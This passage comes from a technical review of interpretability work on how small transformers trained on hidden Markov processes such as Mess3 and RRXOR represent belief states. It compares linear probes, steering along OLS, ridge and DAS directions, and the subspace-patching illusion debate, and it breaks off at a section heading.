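At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, an endless run of 0s takes the constrained probability of A to 0.926 and the exact probability to 0.818, so the warp must pull points back from the corners. But a smooth warp of the plane can't account for all of the difference between constrained and exact beliefs. After 0, 0, 0, 1, the constrained belief gives A a probability of 0.472 and B 0.464, while the exact belief gives A 0.412 and B 0.441. After 1, 1, 1, 0, the values for A and B are swapped. Attention places these two sequences about 0.01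 apart, and a perfect MLP would have to swap their sides and move them about 0.04 apart.

Stretching the plane in a way that treats A and B alike cannot do this without folding it. The MLP would need information from outside the plane, such as a separate trace of the latest token. That trace could lie along a third component, which holds about a tenth of the variance after attention at this setting. The network could also leave a small error.

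*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) suggests the same division of labour on a different task. It examines 45 models in which attention ignores the content of the tokens and averages their vectors. For pairs of tokens, the true belief takes five values, but the belief coordinate after attention takes only three: positive, negative, and zero when the two tokens disagree.

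The final geometry may only approximate the exact belief. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error of a linear probe for the belief kept falling, roughly as a power law. In one further run, ten times longer again, the error reached a minimum, rose and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts notes that a finite transformer can't express the exact posterior, and suggests that the network passes close to it on the way to a nearby representation that it can express. He expected the plateau before it appeared, based on a simple model of this process, although the model doesn't fit the curve quantitatively. Only one network was trained for this long, so the rise could be peculiar to it.

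### What the match says about use

Piotrowski and colleagues identify which parts of the head produce the intermediate geometry and why it differs from the exact one, which a probe cannot do. If the geometry were an accidental by-product, it would be unlikely to have the right decay rate and the right relation between attention and vector length, and also to require a second head when x exceeds one third.

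The architecture strengthens the case further, because in a one-layer transformer earlier tokens can influence the prediction at a position only through the attention sum there. The trained models predict well, which requires information from earlier tokens, so their output must depend on that sum. The constrained belief accounts for most of the sum's variation, but the MLP could in principle rely on the rest. Piotrowski and colleagues edited no activations, so they did not test whether moving a point within the plane changes the prediction as the theory implies. They also did not test whether the unembedding uses the final belief plane.

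In a one-layer model, the belief that the MLP produces at one position never reaches another, so later updates can't build on it. With more layers, attention in the second layer could use beliefs built in the first. In the published version of their work, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to deeper models and find that later layers refine the representation. This refinement may or may not use the beliefs at earlier positions.

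Accurate predictions on long sequences don't show whether a transformer uses a recursive algorithm or a parallel sum. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a 2.68-million-parameter transformer trained on HMM sequences of 20 tokens. Its output entropy differs from the exact Bayesian value by an average of 0.000075 bits, and remains close to it on sequences of up to 50 tokens. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a "position-independent recursive algorithm". But a parallel sum whose weights depend only on the distance between tokens is also position-independent, and could extend to longer sequences in the same way.

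## What next-token prediction needs from a belief state

After the last MLP, a transformer turns its final activation into a probability for each token. For a known HMM, a fixed formula gives the correct probabilities from the belief, so one can calculate which parts of the belief the output layer needs. For Mess3 it needs all of the belief, but in other processes very different beliefs can give exactly the same prediction.

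### From beliefs to token probabilities

Let E be the matrix whose entry in row i and column k is the probability that the process emits token k on arriving in state i. An observer with belief b first allows for one move, which gives bT, and then averages the token probabilities over the possible states:

p = bTE

Emneby and colleagues use this formula as the ground truth for their interventions on Mess3. The consequences below are calculations from the definitions of Mess3 and softmax, not published measurements.

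With x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, T moves every belief toward the centre of the triangle, multiplying its distance from the centre by 1 − 3x = 0.85. E does the same with a factor of (3α − 1)/2 = 0.775. The two factors multiply to 0.65875, which gives the exact form of the relation described earlier between beliefs and predictions:

p_i = 0.65875 b_i + 0.11375

For example, the belief after the tokens 0, 0, 1 is (0.540, 0.423, 0.037), and it gives token probabilities of (0.469, 0.392, 0.138).

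Because this relation is one-to-one, neither a probe nor a check of the next prediction after an intervention can show whether the model encodes beliefs or next-token probabilities. An edit that changes the belief by δ should change the prediction by 0.65875δ, and an edit to a stored prediction would have the same effect. Distances between points don't help either, because the formula shrinks them all by the same factor.

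### The bend in the logits

With a softmax output, a perfect network's logits must be z_i = log p_i + k, where k is the same for every token. The constant k can differ between inputs without affecting the predictions, but the difference between any two logits, z_i − z_j, must equal log(p_i/p_j).

The logarithm bends the triangle. Along the edge where C has probability zero, the correct log-ratio of tokens 0 and 1 does not rise in proportion to the belief in A:

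| Belief (A, B, C) | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Log-ratio | Straight line from midpoint to corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.509 | 0.377 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.608 | 0.278 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.707 | 0.180 | 1.37 | 1.53 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.773 | 0.114 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

The same change in belief shifts the log-ratio more than twice as much near the corner as near the midpoint. The sides of the triangle also bulge outward. In the space of logit differences, the midpoint of a side is 71% as far from the centre as a corner is, compared with 50% in an ordinary equilateral triangle.

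The bend limits how accurately a linear edit can steer the network. Suppose the network predicts perfectly, and an experimenter sets its logits halfway between those for the beliefs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The prediction then matches a belief of about (0.79, 0.20, 0.01), while the midpoint of the two beliefs is (0.75, 0.25, 0). The error is small, so a linear edit can still look roughly right, but even an ideal edit direction would not remove it.

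### The plane that the unembedding reads

The unembedding for Mess3 multiplies the normalised activation, a vector of 64 numbers, by a matrix with one row per token. Adding the same amount to all three logits does not change the softmax probabilities, so only the differences between rows matter. The row for token 0 minus the row for token 1, and the row for token 1 minus the row for token 2, are two independent differences that span a plane, called the readout plane. After the final LayerNorm, the probabilities depend only on the activation's position in this plane, and moving the activation in any of the 62 dimensions perpendicular to it has no effect on them.

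The limit holds only after the LayerNorm. If someone adds a large vector before the LayerNorm, it scales the whole activation back to a standard size. This shrinks the part in the readout plane, so an edit in an otherwise irrelevant direction can change the prediction. The limit also depends on the tiny vocabulary. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens and usually fewer dimensions than tokens, so its unembedding can respond to every direction.

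If the network predicts Mess3 perfectly, the points in its readout plane must form a linear image of the bent simplex. Shai and colleagues' probe recovered a straight simplex, with a typical error below 0.02 after the LayerNorm. The probe could not have fit this closely using the readout plane alone, because a linear map cannot straighten the bend without the errors described earlier.

An accurate probe must therefore take some of its information from outside the readout plane, where edits at that point in the network do not affect the output. The network may well contain a straight simplex because an earlier computation used it or produced it as a by-product, but the unembedding does not use the part that straightens it. Emneby and colleagues found visibly distorted simplexes when they chose directions by their effect on the output.

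### Different beliefs with the same prediction

To separate beliefs from next-token predictions, researchers need a process in which several beliefs share a prediction. The Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, is the simplest example. Shai and colleagues point out that three of its beliefs all give the next token a 50% chance of being 0. They are the uniform belief, an even split between the first two states, and certainty that the random bit comes next. These beliefs make different predictions about the token after that:

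| Tokens seen | Belief (0 next, 1 next, random next) | Chance of 0 next | Chance of 0 after that, if the next is 0 | Chance of 0 after that, if the next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a predictor treats the histories 1, 0 and 0, 1 as the same because they give the same probabilities for the next token. If that token is a 0, the one after it is always 1 for the first history and always 0 for the second. The predictor can do no better than 50/50 on that second token, so it loses one bit where it could have predicted with certainty.

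In *36*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Riechers said that predicting the next token again and again results in predicting the entire future. A model must keep two belief states distinct if they give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later tokens, or its loss will be higher later in the sequence.

The argument is conclusive for a recurrent network but not for a transformer, which can use attention to recompute the difference from the original tokens. A transformer must keep the two histories available, which it does automatically because every token has its own position in the input, but it need not form distinct beliefs at each position along the way. Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesize, rather than prove, that a transformer's layers together hold everything about the past that bears on the future.

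### RRXOR

RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, provides the main experimental test. Its HMM has five states. In one, a new triple is about to start. In two more, the first bit has been a 0 or a 1. In the last two, both random bits are out and the third must be a 1 or must be a 0. Only the last two states favour one token over the other, so

P(next is 1) = 1/2 + (b_must-be-1 − b_must-be-0)/2

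Beliefs over five states have four dimensions, and this formula reduces them to a single number. An observer certain that the first bit was 0 and an observer certain that it was 1 both give the second bit a 50% chance of being 1. But if the second bit is 1, the observer certain of a 0 knows that the next bit will be 1, while the other knows that it will be 0.

Applying Bayes' rule from the stationary distribution produces 36 beliefs, the number Shai and colleagues give. By direct calculation, these beliefs yield only 11 different next-token predictions, and ten of the 36 beliefs predict 50/50.

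Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on RRXOR, using the same architecture as their Mess3 network. Linear probes could not recover the belief geometry from the final layer or any other single layer, but a linear probe on the concatenated activations of all layers recovered it.

They then measured the distances between pairs of beliefs as represented in the transformer, and compared them with the distances between the true beliefs and between the next-token predictions. The distances between the true beliefs matched well, with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on another accounts for). The distances between the next-token predictions gave an R² of only 0.31. For Mess3, both comparisons necessarily showed a close match.

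The gap between 0.95 and 0.31 is less direct evidence about the network than it appears. If the images are the positions that the probe assigns, as the paper's description suggests, then training the probe has already pulled them toward the true beliefs. Once that fit is good, a weak match with next-token distances follows from RRXOR itself. The good fit is better evidence about the network, because a network that kept only its next-token predictions would have had just 11 distinct values, and no probe could have recovered 36 beliefs from them.

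It is harder to say how much of that success comes from training. RRXOR allows only 1,046 sequences of up to ten tokens, while the joined vector has at least 256 entries. If those entries were random, a least-squares fit would explain about a quarter of the variation by chance. That is far too little to reproduce the geometry, but it makes held-out data and an untrained baseline more important here than for Mess3, which has about 85 times as many sequences. Shai and colleagues report their shuffling and cross-validation for Mess3. For RRXOR, the evidence that training matters is the link between probe error and loss.

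The network also has no component that reads the joined vector. Each attention head and MLP reads the residual stream at one depth, whereas the joined vector combines all depths. Different layers might use different parts of the geometry, but no component could use all of it in the form the probe recovers. To test whether the network relies on the geometry, an experimenter would have to edit several layers consistently.

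### Why the last layer can drop distinctions

Shai explained the final layer's result to Filan by pointing out that no attention follows that layer, so it needs only what the next prediction requires. RRXOR has two tokens and therefore only one difference between logits, so the prediction can depend on just one direction after the final LayerNorm. This is an even tighter limit than for Mess3. A network could preserve all four belief dimensions there, but at least three would not affect the prediction.

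Something similar happens in models trained on text. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with language-model designs that separate memory from prediction. In the ordinary transformer, a probe for recovering the previous token from activations has a loss of 2.16 at layer 10 and 3.98 at layer 12, so the previous token becomes much harder to recover just before the output. The previous token is not a belief state, though, so this result supports the general pattern but not the specific account of RRXOR.

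That account explains why the last layer can lose distinctions, but not why it does. Riechers told Filan that he didn't know why the network would shed them, since keeping them has no obvious downside. The account also doesn't explain why no earlier layer contains the complete geometry. Filan suggested that the last layer might hold the information needed to predict the next token, the layer before it the information needed for the token after that, and so on. Riechers doubted that the division was so clean, because a network with N layers could then model only processes whose memory extends N tokens back.

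### A network without linear beliefs

Rick Goldstein's hand-built transformer solves RRXOR without a linear belief geometry. The following procedure illustrates how this is possible, though it does not describe Goldstein's weights. A sequence can be divided into triples in three ways, depending on where the first complete triple starts. A predictor can start by giving the three divisions equal weight, then check each triple as it comes in. If the third bit is not the exclusive-or of the first two, that division is impossible and its weight drops to zero. Otherwise, its weight doubles relative to a division that treats the same bit as random. Let w be the share of the total weight on the division in which the next bit completes a triple. Then the chance that the next bit is 1 is 1/2 + w/2 if the last two bits differ and 1/2 − w/2 if they match.

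After two 0s, all three divisions are still possible and have equal weight, so w is 1/3 and the chance of a 1 is 1/3, which matches Bayes' rule on the five states. The procedure gives the optimal prediction after every sequence, and its weights and latest bits together determine the full belief. But the belief in "must be 1" is w when the last two bits differ and zero when they match. No linear map can compute that from the weights and the separate bits, because it requires comparing the bits and multiplying w by the result. A network that stored the weights and bits separately and combined them only in its final MLP would contain all the information in the belief, but not a linear image of the belief's geometry.

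Theory doesn't predict the linear encoding that trained networks develop. Shai told Filan that he had no good explanation for it, since computational mechanics implies that the information should be present but not where or in what form. Goldstein's example also affects how to interpret a failed probe, because a network with no linear belief geometry may still compute exactly what Bayes' rule would.

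### Positions on a grid

A more recent test, *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), uses a process in which position plays the role of a belief. A walker on a square grid moves left, right, up or down and must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The network receives up to eight moves and predicts the next one. The walker's position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict all future moves, so the order of the earlier moves does not matter.

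In one variant, three positions have obstacles to their left and right, so the only available moves are up and down, with equal probability. The three positions give the same next-step prediction, but one of them is the endpoint, so their futures differ after that step. This reproduces the main feature of RRXOR in a setting where the extra information is easy to picture.

In the transformers, the three positions had distinct activations after the first attention layer. A linear probe could recover from these activations the walker's average horizontal and vertical displacement per step and the logarithm of the number of steps. The study also fitted a linear map in the opposite direction, from these three quantities to the activations, with R² values between 0.86 and 0.99. The three quantities therefore account for most of the variance in the activations at that stage, which successful decoding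 alone would not show.

The MLP then converts this map into a form suited to predicting the next step. Probes for position are much less accurate after the MLP, especially in the variant with obstacles. Near the output, the activations instead follow the logarithms of the next-step probabilities, as softmax requires. At least 91% of the variation in the logits lies in two dimensions. Adding the same constant to every logit at a given step would leave the predictions unchanged, but the networks don't complicate the logits in this way.

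According to the study, the network separates the positions because position is the easiest summary for attention to compute. The attention head gives roughly equal weight to all past moves and averages their vectors, which yields the average displacement in a single step. The MLP then discards what predicting the next move doesn't require. This explanation fits the one-layer transformers better than the idea that later predictions will need the positions. With only one layer, later tokens can't use the result of attention at an earlier token, so keeping two positions distinct can't improve any later prediction.

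The study also trained 60 recurrent networks, which have to carry the position forward to predict later moves, whereas transformers can recompute it from the moves each time. The recurrent networks matched the transformers' loss, and probes could recover both the position and the next-step prediction from their hidden states. But the position accounted for only part of the variation in those states and never appeared as a separate stage. The recurrent networks therefore represented the position less cleanly than the transformers did, even though they needed it more.

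## Steering a Mess3 model along probe directions

In 2026 Emneby and colleagues edited the activations of the network that Shai and colleagues had trained on Mess3, so that they would represent different beliefs. Editing along the directions of an ordinary least-squares probe barely changed the predictions, even though that probe recovers the belief simplex almost perfectly. The predictions followed the requested beliefs closely when the edits used a probe that fits the beliefs about 40 times worse.

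### Three planes and 496 targets

The team made its edits at the final LayerNorm, at the last token, after which only the unembedding and softmax remain. They ran all 9,840 sequences of one to eight tokens through the network, calculated the exact belief for each, and weighted each sequence by its probability under the HMM. A Mess3 belief has two degrees of freedom, so each method they compared identifies a plane in the 64-dimensional activation space.

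The OLS probe is the kind Shai and colleagues fitted. Fitting a ridge probe minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small unless larger ones improve the fit a lot. The team fitted about a dozen ridge probes with different values of λ and kept the one that steered best, which had λ = 0.1.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) selects its plane by how edits within it change the output. It takes the activations from two inputs, a base and a source, and applies the same rotation to both. It then copies two of the rotated coordinates from the source into the base, undoes the rotation and lets the network finish its computation. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the output as close as possible to the ideal prediction for the source's belief.

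To steer with a probe whose reading is Wa + c, the team added

Δa = W⁺δ

where δ is the desired change in belief and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. This is the shortest edit that changes the probe's reading by δ, and it always lies in the probe's plane.

They started from three beliefs, one near each corner of the triangle, and steered in 20 small steps toward each of 496 targets. The targets form an even triangular grid with 31 points along each side. The HMM gives the correct next-token probabilities for every target. The intervention error is the squared distance between these probabilities and the network's output, averaged over targets and starting beliefs.

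| Plane | Probe error | Intervention error | Variance of activations | Angle to DAS plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 1.16 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Ridge | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |

DAS doesn't fit a probe, so the team measured its probe error by fitting a linear readout on its plane afterwards. The angle is the largest that any direction in one plane makes with the other plane. It is usually above 80 degrees for two random planes in 64 dimensions, so planes at 28.9 degrees are far closer than expected by chance.

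The OLS intervention error is about what an edit with no effect would produce. The calculated error for an unedited network is roughly 0.21 to 0.36, depending on whether the starting beliefs give their nearest state a probability of 0.78 or 0.99. The ridge and DAS errors are less than a hundredth of the OLS error and correspond to a typical error of about 0.025 in each token probability. The team also steered 20 random starting beliefs toward each corner at 20 strengths. Steering along the OLS directions hardly changed the output, while steering along the ridge directions mostly changed it by the right amount.

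Overfitting can't explain why steering with the OLS probe failed. The main fit used every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so there were no unseen sequences in that range. When the team instead fitted the probes on 80% of the sequences, the OLS probe's error on the other 20% was 0.00043, about 11 times lower than the ridge probe's 0.0049, but steering with it still did nothing. Held-out accuracy, the usual safeguard against a bad probe, would therefore have favoured the probe that didn't work for steering.

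### Why the OLS probe picks quiet directions

Emneby and colleagues explain the result using the principal components of the activations. Coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so least squares can set the weight for each component separately. Let z_j be the coordinate of input j along one component and f_j its belief in one state, both measured from their averages. The best weight w minimises

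Σ_j (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σ z_j f_j / (Σ z_j² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by the number of inputs n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

For OLS, λ is zero, so a component with little variance can get a very large weight even if its covariance with the belief is tiny. Ridge prevents this because the denominator can't fall below λ/n.

This made-up example has two components, with variances of 5 and 10⁻⁸. The last two rows show the edits needed to raise the probe's reading by 0.3.

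| | High-variance component | Low-variance component |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 5 | 0.00000001 |
| Covariance with the belief | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| OLS weight | 0.1 | 100 |
| Ridge weight, λ/n = 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Squared error removed by OLS | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| OLS edit | 0.000003 | 0.003 |
| Ridge edit | 3.0 | 0.03 |

Decoding relies almost entirely on the high-variance component. The low-variance component reduces the squared error by only 0.0001. The square root of that is 0.01, roughly how much a third 0 in a row changes the belief, so this component matters only for fine detail. Yet its OLS weight is a thousand times that of the high-variance component, and the steering formula makes edits in proportion to the weights. If the output depends only on the high-variance component, the OLS edit barely changes it, while the ridge edit moves it by 1.3 standard deviations.

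The OLS edits in the real network are also tiny. An accurate probe's readings must vary about as much as the beliefs do, so the probe needs large weights where the activations vary little, and with large weights a short edit is enough to change the reading. Based on the variances in the results table, the ridge edits should be about 20,000 times as long as the OLS edits for the same change in belief. Moving from one corner to another takes a ridge edit of length about 6 and an OLS edit of length about 0.0003.

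A larger push along the OLS directions could well change the output. The comparison is still fair, because an edit of 0.0003 would be enough if the network obtained its belief from the OLS plane in the way the probe does. "Causally inert" should therefore be read as a claim about edits of this size. Emneby and colleagues define it through swaps between real inputs, which can make only small changes along a low-variance direction.

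Directions that have no effect individually might still affect the output in combination. To check, the team confined DAS to the seven components with the largest OLS weights, which together account for over 99.9% of the probe's squared weight. They found no direction that changed the output.

### What the sharp picture depends on

A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 0.915 of the OLS probe's squared weight. It adds almost nothing to the variation in the probe's readings, because a component's contribution to that variation is its squared weight times its variance. Deleting it would therefore not visibly change the fractal.

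This component may not reflect anything the network learned. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the 64 entries, so before any learned rescaling they always add up to zero. One direction in the activation space therefore has no variance except rounding error. Emneby and colleagues don't identify the component, and they leave open why quiet directions have any covariance with the belief when the data are exhaustive, so there is no sampling noise. The result doesn't depend on this component, since DAS found nothing usable among the other six either.

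The OLS probe's error is lower than the ridge and DAS probes' errors by more than a factor of 30. The ridge and DAS planes steer the output even though they show a visibly distorted simplex, while the OLS plane shows a nearly perfect simplex but doesn't steer the output. So the accuracy of the published picture depends on information in directions that don't affect the output.

The network may still use the fine structure of the fractal, since even a perfect predictor would have the whole fractal in its readout plane, but bent. The inert directions supply corrections that let a linear map straighten the fractal.

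Probe error and prediction loss fall together during training, but Farrugia-Roberts cautions that this is only a correlation. The steering result shows how they could stop falling together. Once a probe's error is well below the lowest error achievable from the plane that drives the output, further improvement must come at least partly from outside that plane.

### Does the logarithm explain the distortion?

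Emneby and colleagues don't test whether the logarithmic bend in the readout plane causes the distortion in their ridge and DAS pictures. *Towards understanding the representation of belief state* also leaves open how well softmax preserves the geometry. But the size of the effect can be calculated, because Mess3 determines both the beliefs and the ideal logits.

If the network predicts perfectly and a linear probe can use only the readout plane, the best probe multiplies the centred log-probabilities by a single constant, about 0.52, because Mess3 is symmetric in its three states. Over sequences of one to eight tokens, weighted by probability, the squared error summed over the three states is about 0.0032, close to the 0.00321 measured for the DAS plane. The calculation is exact up to four tokens and treats longer sequences like those of four, since the figures barely change by that point.

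The agreement is probably too good, but it suggests that bending could account for all of the DAS distortion. This depends on how the team computed the probe error. Their formula for the intervention error sums the errors over the three tokens. If they instead averaged the probe error over the three states, bending would explain only about a third of the distortion.

The same calculation predicts how far linear steering should miss. This table starts from the belief after three 0s and applies the best linear edit to a perfect network:

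| Target belief | Correct prediction | Prediction after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.114, 0.773, 0.114) | (0.110, 0.778, 0.113) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.443, 0.443, 0.114) | (0.414, 0.425, 0.162) |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.114, 0.443, 0.443) | (0.156, 0.422, 0.422) |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.328, 0.336, 0.336) |

The edit works well for targets at the corners and the centre, and worst for those along the sides. The error averages about 0.001 over the grid of 496 targets, roughly half what the team measured for ridge and DAS. The remaining error could come from the network's own imperfect predictions or from a plane that isn't quite the best one.

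Emneby and colleagues report that the ridge and DAS simplexes have different shapes. This counts against bending as the full explanation, because bending alone would make all three sides bulge in the same way in both simplexes. The ridge penalty may add its own distortion, since it shrinks some directions more than others.

Fitting the probe to the log-probabilities instead of the beliefs would be a more direct test. If bending is the main cause, a single plane should then decode and steer accurately, with little trade-off between the two. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a language model's behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate in its prompt, and that steering and examples have additive effects. Adding to the log-odds of a belief would produce that pattern, which hints that edits to language models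 add up on a logarithmic scale.

### How much the successful steering shows

By itself, the success of DAS is weak evidence about beliefs, because only the readout plane affects the output at this site and DAS can learn that plane. Copying the plane's two coordinates from a source input reproduces the source's prediction exactly, whatever those coordinates represent.

The ridge result is more informative because the ridge probe is fitted without using the output. Its plane explains the beliefs without large weights, and steers almost as well as the plane DAS learned from the output.

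However, the team used the output to choose λ and measured the final intervention error without holding out a separate set of interventions, so the error reported for the ridge probe may be slightly too low. Luck in choosing the best of a dozen probes can't plausibly explain a hundredfold improvement. The larger, practical problem is that choosing λ this way requires knowing the correct output for each edited belief, which is possible in Mess3 but rarely in a language model.

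It's also unclear whether the best λ gives the best directions or the best step lengths. Steering gets worse again when λ is too large, which Emneby and colleagues measure as a loss of faithfulness. This may happen because a larger λ shrinks the probe's weights, which makes the pseudoinverse produce longer edits. In the made-up example, raising λ/n from 0.001 to 5 would halve the weight on the high-variance component and double the edit, so the belief would overshoot its target even though the direction was right. The Mess3 results fit this explanation, because the angle between the ridge and DAS planes doesn't grow as λ rises past its best value. Rescaling each edit to a standard size would separate the effect of direction from the effect of step length.

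Overshoot is one symptom of a more general problem with steering with a probe's weights. The weights combine activations to estimate the belief, and they can be quite different from how the activations change when the belief changes. Suppose one activation equals the belief plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so it gives a large weight to an activation that contains no information about the belief. Emneby and colleagues cite a 2014 paper in which Haufe and colleagues made this point about decoding brain recordings.

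The alternative is to predict the activations from the belief and steer along the resulting directions. The edit to each component is then proportional to its covariance with the belief, without dividing by the variance. In the example these covariances are 0.5 and 0.000001, so nearly the whole edit goes to the high-variance component, and there is no λ to choose. Ridge approaches the same directions as λ grows, as Emneby and colleagues note, but they don't report steering with the covariance directions. If steering with them worked on Mess3, it would show that OLS weights make bad steering vectors, and there would be less reason to doubt the sharp fractal than the OLS result alone suggests.

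### What a test at the last layer can't reach

A plane that is inert at the final LayerNorm may still have mattered to attention or MLP layers earlier in the network.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows that the effect of removing probe directions can depend heavily on where in the model they are removed. It studies small transformers that process nested brackets, with probes for the nesting depth and the distance between brackets. Removing the probe directions from the residual stream had a negligible effect on behaviour, and removing random directions often did more damage. But removing the probe directions only from the queries and keys, which determine the attention weights, reduced attention to the innermost open bracket by 0.78 when 8 dimensions were removed and by 0.89 when 32 were.

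An edit this late also can't show whether the network uses one belief to form the next, because no attention layer follows it. One could address both gaps by running the same comparison of OLS, ridge and DAS after each of the network's four layers and measuring the effect at later positions.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activations along a direction can change the output as expected even when the network doesn't normally use that direction, so a successful edit can also be misleading.

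Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit follows the input but has no connection to the output, so its direction is called disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so its direction is called dormant. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

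If we run the network on x = 1 and swap in the value from x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would have produced the same output, but here the third unit didn't change. The first unit is disconnected from the output, but its value differs between the two inputs. The swap carried that difference into the dormant second unit, which does affect the output.

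Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to name the one of two people who has been mentioned only once. They used DAS to find a direction inside one MLP layer that reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, whereas swapping the layer's entire activation slightly increased the preference. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, its effect dropped to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, going from 141% to 128%.

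Some of the inventors of DAS object to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the check to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer, and found that it fails. Part of that direction also counts as disconnected, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With this part removed, swapping in x = 5 moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the labels are artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden units exchanges their roles. The check is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't establish on its own whether a direction is illusory.

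The full illusion is unlikely at the final LayerNorm of a Mess3 model. It would require a dormant direction in the readout plane, but that plane has only two dimensions, and a model that predicts Mess3 well must vary its activations along both.

Good steering doesn't identify a plane uniquely. Suppose a direction perpendicular to the readout plane copies a coordinate inside it. A swap along the direction halfway between the two would move the readout coordinate by the full correct amount, even though that direction lies 45 degrees from the plane. This may be why the ridge and DAS planes steer about equally well despite being 28.9 degrees apart. Emneby and colleagues compare these planes only with each other, but one could also measure how much of each lies inside the readout plane, which the unembedding's weights define exactly.

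### Edits outside the normal range

Makelov and colleagues warn more broadly about any edit that pushes activations to unnatural values. Emneby and colleagues reply that they limited this risk by targeting only beliefs inside the simplex.

That safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because much of the simplex contains no beliefs that Mess3 can produce. Every belief it can produce gives each state a probability of at least 0.0048, so none of the 90 grid points on the sides of the triangle can occur. Ten more grid points lie in the central hole. At least 100 of the 496 targets are therefore beliefs the network could never have had after seeing a token, and the smaller holes contain others.

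Editing an activation to represent a realistic belief can still make the activation itself unrealistic. In the two-component example, the low-variance component normally varies by about 0.0001, but the ridge edit moves it by 0.03, or 300 times as much. The edit also changes nothing outside the probe's plane, so traces of the old belief can remain there alongside the new one. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* avoids such mixtures by swapping in activations from natural inputs.

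Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods, including DAS, produce activations outside the natural range. They distinguish harmless departures, in directions that later layers ignore, from "pernicious" ones that activate hidden pathways. The Mess3 edits are mostly harmless because they are made after the final LayerNorm, where only a linear map and softmax remain and there are no hidden pathways to activate. The same edits in an earlier layer would pass through attention and MLPs, so this argument would not apply.

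### Steering tests on other models

Emneby and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only published steering test on a Mess3 network. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports the nearest parallel, in which the hidden variable is which of several training tasks a sequence comes from. The researchers moved a hidden representation to chosen points in a simplex of tasks, left the rest of the representation unchanged, and ran the remaining layers. The output matched the intended mixture of tasks throughout the simplex. A rule that picks only the most probable task matched the model near the corners but failed in between, so the model's output depends on the full mixture. Because the edit came before the last layer, more of the network had to respond correctly to it than in the Mess3 test.

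Emneby and colleagues repeated their comparison on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations, this time decoding people's birth years. They swapped one person's value into another's activation and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. With the OLS direction, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge reduced it to 7.1 and DAS to 6.4, so even the best directions removed only about half of the error. The ridge direction largely avoided the top principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times its own, so it was not simply the direction with the most variance. Unlike in Mess3, the OLS probe's weakness was visible on held-out data. Its error rose from 0.05 on the prompts used for fitting to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge error barely changed.

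## Replacing and swapping activations in models with known hidden states

Emneby and colleagues moved activations only within a plane. Replacing the whole activation vector is blunter, but it avoids having to decide which directions matter. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing for Transformer State Dynamics*, built a benchmark around such edits. The benchmark sorts a transformer's activations into clusters, treats each cluster as a candidate hidden state, and tests whether the clusters behave like the states of the HMM that produced the training data.

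A first version appeared in May 2026, and Abdullah X has since replaced its design and headline results. The revised benchmark uses two-layer transformers and HMMs with four states and six tokens. There are three levels of difficulty, which differ in how clearly the tokens reveal the state, and five random seeds at each level. In the easy HMM, a single token can change the odds between two states by a factor of up to 26. The largest factor is 13 in the medium HMM and less than 2 in the hard one. All 15 networks learned to predict the next token with a loss within 0.02 nats of the ideal observer's. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.)

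### Untrained networks and short histories

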